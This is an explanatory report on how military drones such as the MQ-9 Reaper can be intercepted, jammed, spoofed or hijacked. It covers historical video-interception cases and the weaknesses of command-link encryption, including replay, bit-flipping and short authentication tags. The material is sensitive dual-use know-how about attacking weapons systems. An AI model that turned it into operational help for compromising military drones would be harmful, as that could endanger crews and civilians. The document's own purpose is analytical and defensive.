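# Hijacking, spoofing and malware in military drones and other unmanned systems

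## How a military drone system is built and where it can be attacked

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew on board, together with its control station, radio links and support software. Armed forces use these systems in the air, at sea and on land for surveillance, supply and attack. "Drone" usually means the vehicle alone, but much of what keeps it under control is elsewhere, including control-station computers, satellite terminals, maintenance laptops and waypoint files. An attacker may get in through any of these, and what the attacker gains depends heavily on which one.

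The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft made by the American company General Atomics, is the easiest system to analyze from public documents because the U.S. Air Force publishes so much about how its crews fly it. It has a 66-foot wingspan, a ground-based crew of two, and a load of Hellfire missiles and guided bombs, according to *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from the Air National Guard's 178th Wing. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* describes the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes the ground control station, the satellite link, spare equipment, and the crews who operate and maintain it all. Under maintenance rules issued by the U.S. Air Force (2023), mechanics track the status of the aircraft, ground station and communication equipment separately instead of giving the whole system a single status.

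### One Reaper sortie, part by part

Before takeoff, the crew or colleagues who will not fly prepare a set of files covering weather, fuel, diversion airfields, communications and the "emergency mission", the route the aircraft will fly by itself if it loses contact. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual for Reaper crews, requires planning to cover all of these. The aircraft takes off with any wrong entry made at this stage, whether accidental or deliberate.

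A small crew launches the aircraft from a ground control station at an airfield near the area of operations. The station contains the computers and controls people use to plan a mission and fly the aircraft. An antenna beside the runway sends the pilot's stick and throttle commands by line-of-sight radio, which typically reaches about 70 nautical miles. On board, the autopilot (the computer and software that keep the aircraft flying) turns those commands into movements of the throttle and control surfaces. The aircraft finds its position with several units that combine satellite navigation with inertial navigation, which works out position from measured acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. All of these units must work at takeoff, but the pilot may continue after a failure if at least two still work. Spare units help against breakdown but probably help less against a false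 satellite signal, which would reach every receiver at once.

After takeoff, a second crew, often on another continent, takes over by satellite. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a flight of 31 August 2025, a Reaper flew for 19 hours over the Middle East while its pilot and sensor operator sat at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The command link carries orders to the aircraft, and the return link carries back video and telemetry, the aircraft's own readings of position, speed and engine state. At least once an hour, the crew check fuel, oil, electrics, engine, datalink and the state of the emergency mission. They also communicate with other units by radio, telephone and text chat. Because they can't see the aircraft or its surroundings directly, everything they believe about it comes through a screen or a headset.

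The autopilot does a good deal without commands from the crew. When the engine failed at the end of that flight, the aircraft tried to restart it five seconds later and again some minutes after that, before the crew made their own attempts.

Before releasing a weapon, the crew must positively identify the target. If the weapon needs laser guidance, the sensor operator works the laser. The U.S. Air Force manual requires the crew to stay two switch positions away from release until they intend to shoot, with the master arm switch safe and the trigger untouched. Release authority, which determines who may give permission to fire, is a separate matter. The manual also warns that, even without an attack, the pilot's displays don't clearly distinguish a loaded GBU-12 bomb from certain empty racks set up for training, so crews must follow a fixed loading and selection order to avoid dropping a real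 bomb.

On the way home, the pilot deletes waypoints from the emergency mission until its whole route is within radio range of the launch crew, who then take back control of the aircraft and land it. Automatic takeoff and landing, introduced in the 2023 manual, is changing this division of labour because a distant crew can supervise both over the satellite link. This requires fewer people at the forward airfield and depends more on software and navigation.

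On the ground, armourers make the weapons safe, then mechanics service the aircraft using electronic logs and test equipment. Private companies do much of this work. The contractor Amentum supplies both maintenance and launch crews for the Reaper, and General Atomics analysed the aircraft's data logs after the August 2025 accident. The cause was a chafed wire inside a fuel control unit. The standard factory inspection would not have found it because inspectors do not remove the top cover. Nobody had tampered with the part, but it had passed from a supplier through two air bases into a combat aircraft with a hidden defect, and a deliberate defect could reach an aircraft the same way.

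### What changes in other unmanned systems

Small drones have cheaper versions of the same parts. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes a flight controller with its sensors and firmware (the software stored in a device that runs its hardware), a ground station that may be an ordinary computer program, and a radio link between the two. An FPV drone, which a pilot flies through its own camera, is simpler still, with no satellite link or second crew. It often carries explosives, and the vehicle itself serves as the weapon when it reaches its target.

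Jamming can break the radio link these aircraft depend on, so both sides in Ukraine have looked for ways to rely on it less. The Atlantic Council dates the first large-scale use of fibre-optic drones to August 2024, when Russia flew them against Ukrainian supply lines in the Kursk region. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains that a cable thinner than fishing line unrolls behind the drone and carries both video and control signals. The cable routinely snaps on long flights, and DroneXL (2026) describes drones that then switch to radio, which makes them vulnerable to jamming again. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports on drones that instead finish an attack by themselves after the signal fades, provided that a pilot has first brought them close enough.

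In their basic form, long-range one-way attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly to stored coordinates without an operator. They have no command link to seize, so the obvious targets are the stored route and the navigation system. Some weapons navigate by terrain matching, comparing images from a downward-looking camera with an on-board database. David Axe writes in his newsletter *Trench Art* that such a munition can find its way without satellites or distant human operators.

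A sea drone is usually a low, fast boat packed with explosives. Because its antenna sits barely above the water, the horizon is close, and operators need a satellite link or a relay to steer it over long distances. Hills and buildings similarly obstruct radio links to ground robots, but unlike aircraft, these robots can stop and wait. Ukrainian units use them heavily for front-line supply. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) quotes a robot-company commander who was developing a ground platform that launches explosive drones controlled over fibre, and reports that most fibre systems now carry a radio backup.

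### The basic kinds of attack

Five terms cover most of what outsiders try. News reports often use "hacking" for all of them, which hides large differences.

- **Interception** means receiving a signal meant for someone else without changing it. Example: a soldier with a suitable receiver watches the unscrambled video from an enemy drone.
- **Jamming** means drowning a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Example: a transmitter in a trench makes an approaching FPV pilot's control signal fail.
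- **Spoofing** means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one. Example: a drone accepts imitation satellite signals and places itself several kilometres from where it is.
- **Hijacking** means making the vehicle obey someone other than its rightful operator. Example: researchers injected their own control commands into a small drone's poorly protected Wi-Fi link, a demonstration described by Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.
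- **Malware** is software that does something the owner of a computer does not want. Example: a program on a maintenance laptop copies flight logs and passes them on.

The first four describe what happens to a signal or a vehicle, whereas malware is a tool that can be used to spy, disable or, in principle, take control.

### Lost-link behaviour

Every radio link fails sometimes, so designers decide beforehand what the vehicle will do when it stops receiving its operator's signal. Sharifi and colleagues note that a small drone may hover, return home or land, depending on its autopilot settings. The Reaper flies an emergency mission, and its pilots must keep the route for that mission current throughout the flight, allowing for weather, threats, high ground and closed airspace.

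Crews sometimes use this ability on purpose. In December 2014, a Reaper over the Middle East lost its generator. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, its crew programmed a route to an emergency landing crew, then switched off the satellite link to save the battery. The aircraft got there and the landing crew gained control, but too little power remained for a safe landing.

An attacker who can only jam therefore does not capture a Reaper. Jamming cuts the crew off from the aircraft, which then follows a stored plan written by its own side. The attacker still benefits because the surveillance or attack stops and the aircraft's next moves become more predictable. The attacker also chooses when to jam, and losing control is much worse for the crew at some moments than at others.

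Losing the uplink during landing can lead to a crash, as two Reaper accidents show. At a Kuwaiti air base in September 2020, a Reaper lost its uplink while rolling out after landing because another unit was trying to launch its own Reaper on the same frequency. The built-in procedure increased engine power to take off again, and the aircraft left the runway and was wrecked, at a cost of about $42 million, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. In August 2023, another Reaper lost its uplink at touchdown, climbed away automatically, stalled and crashed. The U.S. Air Force board investigating that crash also blamed the crew for failing to carry out the go-around procedure.

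The stored emergency mission can also fail. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, an MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, suffered a computer fault in January 2016 that probably corrupted its emergency mission, and it headed for an unplanned waypoint. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017 was due to signal loss* (2019) describes a Predator that never attempted its emergency mission. Two weeks later another Predator lost its link at 13,000 feet, and the Air Force had not found the wreckage when the inquiry closed.

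None of these boards blamed an enemy. The cases show that loss of signal alone, without any false command, can destroy an aircraft. They don't give a failure rate, because boards sit only when something has gone badly wrong, and presumably the crew recovers the aircraft after most lost links.

Jamming can also leave a drone more vulnerable to false navigation signals. Most small drones use satellite navigation as their only source of position for tasks such as returning home, according to Sharifi and colleagues, and an operator who has been cut off cannot correct a false position.

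### Five levels of compromise

It helps to grade an attack by what the attacker achieved, whatever the method.

1. **Watch:** the attacker sees the video, telemetry or files and changes nothing.
2. **Block:** the attacker stops the system from doing its job, or cuts it off from its operator.
3. **Mislead:** the vehicle or its crew act on false information, while the rightful side still gives the orders.
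4. **Command:** the vehicle carries out the attacker's orders.
5. **Fire:** the attacker makes the weapon go off.

The levels are listed in order of seriousness, but an attacker can skip some of them. A jammer, for example, can block a drone without ever having seen its video. Success at one level also doesn't give access to the next. Someone watching the video has a receiver tuned to the return link, which doesn't provide access to the command link. That link runs the other way and may have its own encryption (scrambling) and authentication (proof of who sent a message). Blocking a signal takes only noise, while misleading a drone takes a signal good enough to pass for the real one. A drone misled about its position still follows its owner's plan, so the attacker can alter its path but cannot point its camera or tell it to turn back.

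In the Kuwait accident, the interfering transmitter was a genuine Reaper ground station, on the right frequency and with the other aircraft in its beam. Air Combat Command reports that the aircraft lost contact with its own station and fell back on its lost-link procedure, but does not report any transfer of control to the other station. This suggests that sending on the right frequency can block a Reaper's link but is not enough to take over the aircraft, although this was a single accident and not a security test.

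An attacker who controls the command link may also still be unable to fly the aircraft. In November 2015 a legitimate launch crew took over a Reaper without first calibrating their station for that type, and the aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and crashed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The following March a Predator crew lost the return link and wrongly assumed that the command link had gone too. The throttle at their station was at idle, and the aircraft, still receiving that command, descended and crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) calls this being "commanded in the blind". A hijacker who couldn't see the telemetry would face the same problem and would have less training than these crews.

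To fire a Reaper's weapons, the crew must set an arming switch and pull a trigger as well as control the aircraft. The switch and trigger are in the ground station, so they impede an intruder who must go through the crew but do much less to stop one who can imitate the station completely. On an FPV drone, an explosive boat or a one-way attack drone, steering the vehicle also aims the warhead, so the fuze is the only separate safeguard left.

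The table below gives the highest level that an attack on each part could reach in principle. Most real attacks stop well short of that level.

| Part attacked | Watch | Block | Mislead | Command | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and telemetry link | Yes | Yes | If the crew accept a false picture | No | No |
| Command link | Yes | Yes | No | If false orders pass as genuine | If false release orders pass too |
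| Satellite navigation receiver | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Autopilot and its firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it also controls the weapon |
| Ground control station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the intruder gets past crew and switches |
| Planning and maintenance computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through altered software | Through altered software |
| Weapon and its release system | No | Yes | If its guidance accepts false data | No | If someone has tampered with release or fuze |

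## Interception of drone video by insurgents and intelligence agencies

When a drone sends video by radio, any suitable antenna in the signal's footprint, the area where the signal is strong enough to use, can receive it. Unless the sender has encrypted the video, the antenna's owner can watch it. Receiving a signal leaves no trace at the transmitter, so the known cases came to light through captured laptops, leaked files and boasts, and there have presumably been others.

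A drone's video signal can be received over a large area. The distance to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the aircraft's height. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin put the reception radius for a drone flying at 1,500 metres over flat ground at just under 140 kilometres, and noted that a good antenna can make up for a weak transmitter.

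Video relayed by satellite can be received much further away. In November 2001 John Locker, a British satellite enthusiast, noticed six new channels on Telstar 11, a commercial satellite that distributes television to Europe. Four carried live video from crewed and uncrewed American surveillance aircraft looking for smugglers in Bosnia and Kosovo. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2002), the U.S. military encoded the video between the aircraft and a naval base in Norfolk, Virginia, then sent it unencoded through Telstar to troops in Europe. Anyone between Madrid and Minsk with an ordinary satellite television receiver could watch it and read the coordinates of whatever the camera was pointing at. This "watch" level of compromise took no skill, and Locker told CBS News, "I am not a hacker." He made dozens of calls to warn the military, and one officer answered that the problem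 was a "known hardware limitation". The Center reported that the broadcasts were still open five months later, but it found no direct evidence that any armed group had used them.

### Why the U.S. military left its video open

The openness of the video was partly deliberate. In the *Security* chapter of *Concept of Operations for Endurance Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1996), the U.S. Air Force's plan for its long-endurance drones, Lamb and Stone write that the programmes were meant to produce unclassified imagery that the United States could release to others. In the chapter on *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, they describe an analogue video link for the Predator and an experimental service that broadcast its unclassified video to troops in Bosnia, who liked it. Hodge and Shachtman, in *Insurgents Intercept Drone Video in King-Size Security Breach* (2009), quote a 1996 Air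 Combat Command presentation that described the Predator as "designed to operate with unencrypted data links".

Hardware was another reason the video was not encrypted. Bellovin suspected that adding an encryption device in 1995 would have made the Predator noticeably heavier and more expensive, at a time when the United States didn't expect to fight anyone able to intercept its signals. Manufacturers then built many ground stations to the same open design, all of which would later need changing. General Atomics, the Predator's maker, also used its own communications technology for some links, so widely used encryption systems weren't easily compatible with them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*.

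After 2001, many more people needed to watch drone video. In 2002 the military developed ROVER, a receiver that shows troops on the ground what an aircraft overhead is filming. Military radios of the time couldn't handle encrypted video from drones, so ROVER's developers used separate equipment to receive the unencrypted feed, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2010). RealClearWorld's *Militants Can Snoop on Most U.S. Planes* (2009) points out that crewed fighters and bombers fed the same receivers, so their video could be intercepted too.

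In *Intercepting Predator Video* (2009), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that leaving the video unencrypted was probably the right decision, because scrambling a picture is easy but getting secret keys to everyone entitled to see it is hard. A command link has a few users with security clearances at well-guarded bases, whereas the video went to soldiers of several nationalities, in bad conditions, on terminals the enemy might capture. If a key failed to arrive, a unit under fire would lose its view from above. Officials gave the Wall Street Journal a similar reason, quoted in Willison's *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (2009). Some feared that encryption would slow sharing within the military and with allies.

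Schneier also states that the Predator's command channel was always encrypted. This is hard to reconcile with the 1996 reference to unencrypted "data links", because the Predator's line-of-sight link carried both commands and video. The interceptions described below all involved video.

### Iraq, 2008 and 2009

In December 2008, U.S. forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained drone video files. In July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops, and some officials concluded that groups trained and funded by Iran were regularly intercepting and sharing the feeds. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* gives this sequence and also reports at least one case in Afghanistan. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) dates the first discovery to July 2009, probably because it conflates the two finds.

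The public learned of the interceptions on 17 December 2009, when the Wall Street Journal published *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009). The article reported that militants had regularly captured Predator video with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95 online. A defence official confirmed the story that day and said the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). But other officials told reporters that encryption was still under way and would be slow, because the military had at least 600 unmanned vehicles and thousands of ground stations to upgrade.

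Officials said they had no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The U.S. military had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with how the system works, because a receiver that picks up video transmits nothing to the aircraft. This report therefore classifies the Iraq case as "watch".

Gorman and colleagues pointed out that the intercepted video could show insurgents which roads and buildings were under surveillance. The Air Force's intelligence chief replied that "nothing is compromised" if the viewer doesn't know how the military is using the picture, as Security Magazine reported in January 2010. The officials who spoke to the news agencies named no operation that had failed because of the leak.

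### The dispute over SkyGrabber

Robert Graham, the head of Errata Security, objected the next day that SkyGrabber couldn't have done what the newspapers described. The program eavesdrops on satellite internet. A satellite broadcasts the downloads of thousands of customers together, and SkyGrabber picks out the pieces and reassembles them into music, picture and video files. Graham (2009) explained that it can therefore save a video that someone is downloading but can't show a live feed, and that a satellite television card can't process a signal taken directly from a Predator. One of SkyGrabber's developers also described it to the Journal as a tool for capturing content that other users download.

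Graham offered several other explanations. SkyGrabber may have been on the laptops for another purpose, while the militants intercepted the drone video with different commercial equipment or a stolen ROVER. This is quite plausible, because people in Baghdad commonly used the program to get football matches and films for free, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*. Graham also suggested that the military may have been relaying the video over satellite internet, where someone looking for pornography came across it.

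The satellite explanation has precedents in the Balkans and Iraq. In the Balkans, the video also leaked at a later stage than the aircraft's own transmission. According to a 2005 CIA report quoted in The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016), one of Saddam Hussein's technicians had probably found and downloaded an unencrypted satellite feed from American drones. Journalists at the time disagreed about the route. Bellovin noted that Wired described direct reception from the aircraft, while CBS described interception from commercial satellites.

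The main finding holds despite Graham's objection. An official confirmed that the militants had the video, and Graham himself allowed that the story might be generally correct. But the well-known claim that a $26 program gave insurgents a live view through a Predator's camera is probably wrong. A militant could learn from saved files what American crews tend to look at, but he would need live video to know when to leave the house. Whether the militants had live video depends on what other equipment they used, and the public record doesn't settle that.

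### How long the repair took

U.S. officials had known of the weakness since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s, but assumed that local adversaries couldn't exploit it. Officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff discussed it again in 2004 and 2005. They were worried about Russia and China, and feared that an enemy might alter the video as well as watch it, so that a commander saw empty ground where a tank brigade was approaching. More senior officers, preoccupied with roadside bombs, largely dismissed the concern, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*. Altering the video would reach "mislead" and is much harder than interception, because the attacker has to replace the real picture with a convincing false one. The reports from Iraq don't describe any attack of this kind.

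Shachtman and Axe reported in *Most U.S. Drones Openly Broadcast Secret Video Feeds* (2012) that more than half of the Predators and Reapers were still broadcasting unencrypted video in October 2012, nearly four years after the first laptop was found. Jonjic-Beitter, in *Mehrheit der US-Drohnen sendet unverschlüsselte Videosignale*, gives their estimate of the fully encrypted share as 30 to 50 percent. Encryption was expected to be complete in 2014, about 18 years after the 1996 plan, and Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) says only that the work "likely" took until then.

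### Ansariya and the listening post on Cyprus

Israel had already suffered much worse consequences from unencrypted drone video. On the night of 4–5 September 1997, Israeli naval commandos landed near the Lebanese village of Ansariya and entered an orchard full of bombs. Twelve of the commandos died. In August 2010 Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, said that his organisation had intercepted Israeli drone transmissions and used them to set up the ambush, according to Ynetnews' *Nasrallah describes 1997 ambush*. JNS's *Mustafa Badr al-Din and the Ansariya Operation* reports that he said in a later speech that Hezbollah had watched the images in real time over two weeks.

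Nasrallah had a reason to advertise this ability, since in the 2010 speech he also used what he presented as intercepted footage to accuse Israel of murdering the Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri. However, his claim about the ambush has support from Israeli sources. The newspaper Maariv had reported the interception in 2007, according to Israel Noticias. The Israeli military had assumed that the ambush happened by chance, but after the speech it appointed experts to examine the footage. Military sources told The Jerusalem Post that the panel was close to concluding that Hezbollah had intercepted the video and used it to plan the ambush. The interception is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim of two weeks of live viewing comes only from Hezbollah.

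This case still ranks only as "watch" on the scale, but it shows the limits of Schneier's argument that eavesdropping carries little risk. He assumed that eavesdroppers would see random video without context, and he thought an ambush based on such video was plausible only in a film. If Nasrallah's account is right, Hezbollah got that context by repeatedly seeing the same stretch of coast.

Nasrallah said that Israel encrypted all its drone feeds after the ambush, according to *Hezbollah Claims it Hacked Israeli Drone Video Feeds (Updated)* (2010). Some of that encryption was weak. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA, collected video from Israeli drones at a Royal Air Force site in the mountains of Cyprus, in a programme code-named Anarchist. The Intercept published the details in January 2016 from files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden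 had leaked. According to those files, the site first collected encrypted video signals in 1998. It later captured signals from several types of Israeli drone, including the Heron TP, a very large aircraft first picked up in February 2009. The files include 20 snapshots, some clearly from Israeli drones between February 2009 and June 2010. A separate NSA station at Menwith Hill in England collected more than 20 Israeli drone videos during fighting in Gaza in 2008 by intercepting signals between the aircraft and satellites.

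Many of the feeds looked like television snow because the Israelis had scrambled them with a method similar to the one that protects subscription television. GCHQ's analysts didn't need to know how the Israelis had scrambled the video, because they could use free software to try possible arrangements until a picture appeared. Descrambling a single frame was fairly easy, but according to GCHQ's manual, descrambling video in near real time takes considerable computing power. In *Israeli UAV descrambling with AntiSky*, Kuhn identifies the scrambling as a form of VideoCrypt, an Israeli company's pay-TV system that he had studied in 1994.

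The evidence is unusually good because it comes from the internal papers of the two agencies that intercepted the video. These papers describe an effort to identify which signal belonged to which aircraft and to get early warning of any Israeli strike on Iran. One image from January 2010 shows a missile-shaped object under a Heron TP's wing, though experts told The Intercept that it could be other equipment. Nothing in the published account suggests that either agency sent anything to the drones, so Anarchist is also classed as "watch".

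### Iran's footage from American drones

In February 2019, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, aerospace commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had been "brought under our control" and that Iran had monitored what they collected. MEMRI's *IRGC Aerospace Commander Hajizadeh* (2019) translates a broadcast in which he spoke of up to ten aircraft, and its title refers to thousands of hours of footage. Iranian media released an edited video of a surveillance flight, a drone making a forced landing, and an explosion destroying a drone on the ground.

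Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public sources, checked the video against satellite images. Coordinates on the screen matched buildings and roads around Haditha in western Iraq. A crater appeared at the crash site between June 2016 and August 2017, and a reader later narrowed this to one week in July 2016. The wreck looked like a Gray Eagle, a U.S. Army relative of the Predator. Bellingcat concluded that the footage was probably genuine but did not support the claim of control, because an attacker in command of the aircraft could have flown it towards Iranian territory or crashed it much harder.

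How Iran got the footage is unknown. It may have intercepted a link, broken into a command centre as it claimed, or obtained the recording from an American ally. The date doesn't prove that encryption had failed, because the refit due in 2014 covered Predators and Reapers, while the Army ran its Gray Eagles separately. Iran claimed "command", but the video shows at most that it could watch drone footage. Its better-known claim, to have captured an American RQ-170 in 2011, rests on different evidence.

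### FPV video in Ukraine

In Ukraine, soldiers near the front now routinely intercept drone video to defend themselves. Many FPV drones still send analogue video. According to Kuhn, drone makers keep it because it has very little delay, the picture gets worse gradually as the signal weakens, and it comes back quickly after a dropout. This helps a pilot who steers by the picture, but anyone nearby with an analogue receiver can also watch.

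The Chuika 3.0, a handheld receiver that intercepts video from FPV drones, is among the most popular products on a Ukrainian government-backed marketplace for military units, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025). dev.ua's *Ukrainians have created electronic warfare against Russian attack drones* reports that more than 20 units were using it and that it could also pick up analogue video from ground robots and longer-range Molniya strike drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Chuyka 3.0* repeats the developer's claim that it can intercept encrypted signals, but gives no evidence. The claim may refer to scrambled analogue video, which is much easier to recover than properly encrypted video. In June 2026 the maker offered a version that shows video from enemy drones on a large screen in a dugout (BlueBird Tech, *Our Company's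 Drone Detector Now Features Video Output*, 2026).

Intercepted FPV video is useful for a few minutes at most, but its meaning is usually obvious. A soldier who recognises his own trench on the screen knows that the drone is coming for him. Larger detection systems also use the video. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Azimuth drone detection system learns to intercept video from Russian UAVs* (2025) reports that operators can use it to work out a drone's direction and approximate arrival time, which helps them shoot it down further away.

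Russian troops also intercept drone video. In Sputnik's *New Handheld Device Lets Russian Troops Hack Ukrainian FPV Drone Feeds* (2026), a Russian marine describes watching Ukrainian analogue feeds live to see whether a drone is flying at his unit. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the marine's account is only a claim, but Euromaidan Press has reported on footage that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone. The footage revealed that the drone could finish an attack by itself, so the Russians learned about a new weapon as well as that particular attack.

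These receivers only intercept video, but some Ukrainian equipment also jams it. EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils Portable System to Jam FPV Drones* describes a module that searches for an analogue video signal, jams it for a few seconds, then searches again. The pilot's commands may still be reaching the drone, but the pilot can't aim it without a picture. A drone on a fibre-optic cable avoids both interception and jamming as long as the cable holds, because it doesn't send its video by radio.

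## Encryption and authentication of command links

To command a drone, an attacker must send orders that it accepts as genuine. On an unprotected link, this takes only a suitable transmitter and knowledge of the message format. In *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, an analysis of civilian drone radios, Shelby (2026) notes that anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can inject commands into links that use version 1 of MAVLink, the open message format of many small drones. If the link is protected, the attacker also needs a secret key or a way around it.

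### One command, from the stick to the aircraft

Suppose a pilot orders a turn. On a well-designed link, the ground station and the aircraft already share a secret key, which is a long random number. The order then goes through these steps:

1. The station gives the message a number one higher than the last.
2. It encrypts the order with the key. An eavesdropper hears only noise and can't tell whether the aircraft is turning for home or lining up an attack.
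3. It computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the message number and every bit of the message. Nobody without the key can work out the right tag for an invented or altered message.
4. The radio sends all this to the aircraft.
5. The aircraft computes the tag for itself and compares the two. If they differ, it drops the message, which stops forgery and also catches damage from interference.
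6. It compares the message number with the highest it has accepted so far. An old number suggests that someone has recorded a genuine transmission and is playing it back, so the aircraft drops that too. Without this check, an attacker who understood nothing of the encryption could record the order that made an aircraft descend and repeat it over a mountain.
7. The aircraft decrypts the order and passes it to the autopilot, which may still refuse it if it breaks a flight limit.

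The counter does not stop an attacker from blocking a command, recording it and delivering it later, provided that no newer command has arrived. Designers therefore add a time stamp or make commands expire quickly.

Short authentication tags are also easier to guess. A random guess at an n-bit tag succeeds once in 2ⁿ tries on average, but designers may be tempted to use a short tag to save space on a slow radio link. If the aircraft checks 100 messages a second, an attacker guessing at random gets past a 16-bit tag in about 11 minutes on average, a 32-bit tag in about 16 months and a 64-bit tag in nearly six billion years.

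### Why encryption without authentication is not enough

Many ciphers use the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits. Wherever the stream has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message, and the receiver generates the same stream to flip it back. Suppose one bit of a message means "climb" if it is 0 and "descend" if it is 1, and the stream has a 1 at that position. The station sends a 1 for "climb". If an attacker changes it to 0 on the way, the receiver flips it back to 1 and the aircraft descends. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the original order, only where that bit is in the message, which is fairly easy to find out if the message format is fixed. A proper authentication tag defeats the attack because the altered message no longer matches it.

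WEP, the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, allowed an attacker to alter messages without knowing the key. Its checksum was meant only to detect accidental errors, and an attacker could adjust it to match the altered message. Researchers published the flaw in 2001. According to Shelby, a reverse engineer later found WEP on some Wi-Fi links of drones made by DJI, a large Chinese manufacturer.

Authentication is more important than secrecy for control of the vehicle. MAVLink's optional message signing leaves commands readable, but it stops people without the key from issuing their own.

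### Guessing the key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker with a billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would on average have to try half of these values to find the key. That would take about five trillion years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the same computers would need roughly 2 × 10⁵¹ years.

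A large quantum computer would reduce the number of steps needed to find a key by brute force to roughly its square root, about 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key. This is a good reason to prefer 256 bits. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's current list of algorithms for sensitive government systems, targets the 256-bit level throughout (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

An attacker who found a flaw in the cipher might not need to guess the key. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles data in repeated rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a new attack on a reduced version. That version had seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, while full AES-128 has ten. The attack doesn't break full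 AES or affect any system in use.

### How protected links fail in practice

Attackers therefore have a much better chance against the people and equipment that hold the keys. AES is a shared-key cipher, so both ends need the same secret key before they can communicate, and someone has to deliver it. Because a Reaper changes crews in flight, at least two ground stations need valid keys. The simplest approach is to give every radio the same key and never change it. Shelby describes this arrangement across whole networks running SiK, a common radio firmware for small drones, where one captured radio can expose all the others.

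Public-key methods make keys easier to deliver. Each device has two linked keys, one it can publish and one it keeps secret. Two devices can use these to agree on a new shared key over an open channel. A device can also sign a message with its secret key, and anyone with the published key can check the signature. These calculations are slow, so a link typically uses them once at the start and then protects the commands with a shared-key cipher. Satellite links slow the initial exchange further, with delays that Shelby puts at up to 600 milliseconds, which favours loading keys before takeoff.

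A drone that comes down in enemy territory still carries its encryption keys. Designers can make the vehicle erase them, store them in a chip that is hard to open, or give each vehicle its own key and change it for every flight. If each vehicle has its own key, the enemy can't use a captured key on other aircraft, though they can perhaps use it to decrypt recordings of the captured drone's last flight.

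Programmers also make mistakes when using a sound cipher. If a vehicle loses power and restarts its counter from zero under the same key, it will accept old recorded commands again. The cipher may also repeat its stream of bits, letting an eavesdropper compare two messages and cancel out the encryption. DJI's OcuSync link avoids this by generating new session keys each time the drone is switched on. But buyers can't always rely on a manufacturer's description. Shelby cites researchers who found that DJI's DroneID signal, which gives the positions of the drone and its operator, was unencrypted despite the company's claims.

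Finally, a valid tag proves only that the message came from equipment holding the key. Commands from an intruder who logs in with a pilot's stolen credentials carry valid tags, and so do commands from malware on the ground station, because the encryption equipment encrypts and tags whatever the station's computer sends it. The Predator that crashed in March 2016 likewise carried out a genuine command that its crew did not mean to send.

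### Encryption does not stop jamming

Encryption and authentication don't prevent jamming, because a jammer can block a command without knowing the key. Other techniques, such as frequency hopping, make jamming harder. The sender and receiver switch channels many times a second in an order that they derive from a shared secret. A jammer that stays on one of 100 channels spoils about one percent of the transmissions, and error-correcting codes can usually repair that. If it covers all 100 instead, it can put only a hundredth of its power into each.

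A jammer close to the drone can cancel this advantage. Over open ground, received power falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer transmits at the same power as the pilot but is ten times closer to the drone, its signal arrives 100 times stronger. An FPV drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers, so its link is weakest in the last seconds of an attack. Some jammers also detect each hop and follow it, although fast hopping makes this difficult.

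A directional antenna favours signals from one direction. The Reaper's satellite antenna points at the sky, so a jammer on the ground reaches it only weakly. An attacker may have more success jamming the satellite's own receiver. A small drone that turns and dives can't easily keep a narrow beam pointed at its pilot, and most small drones carry antennas that receive signals from all directions.

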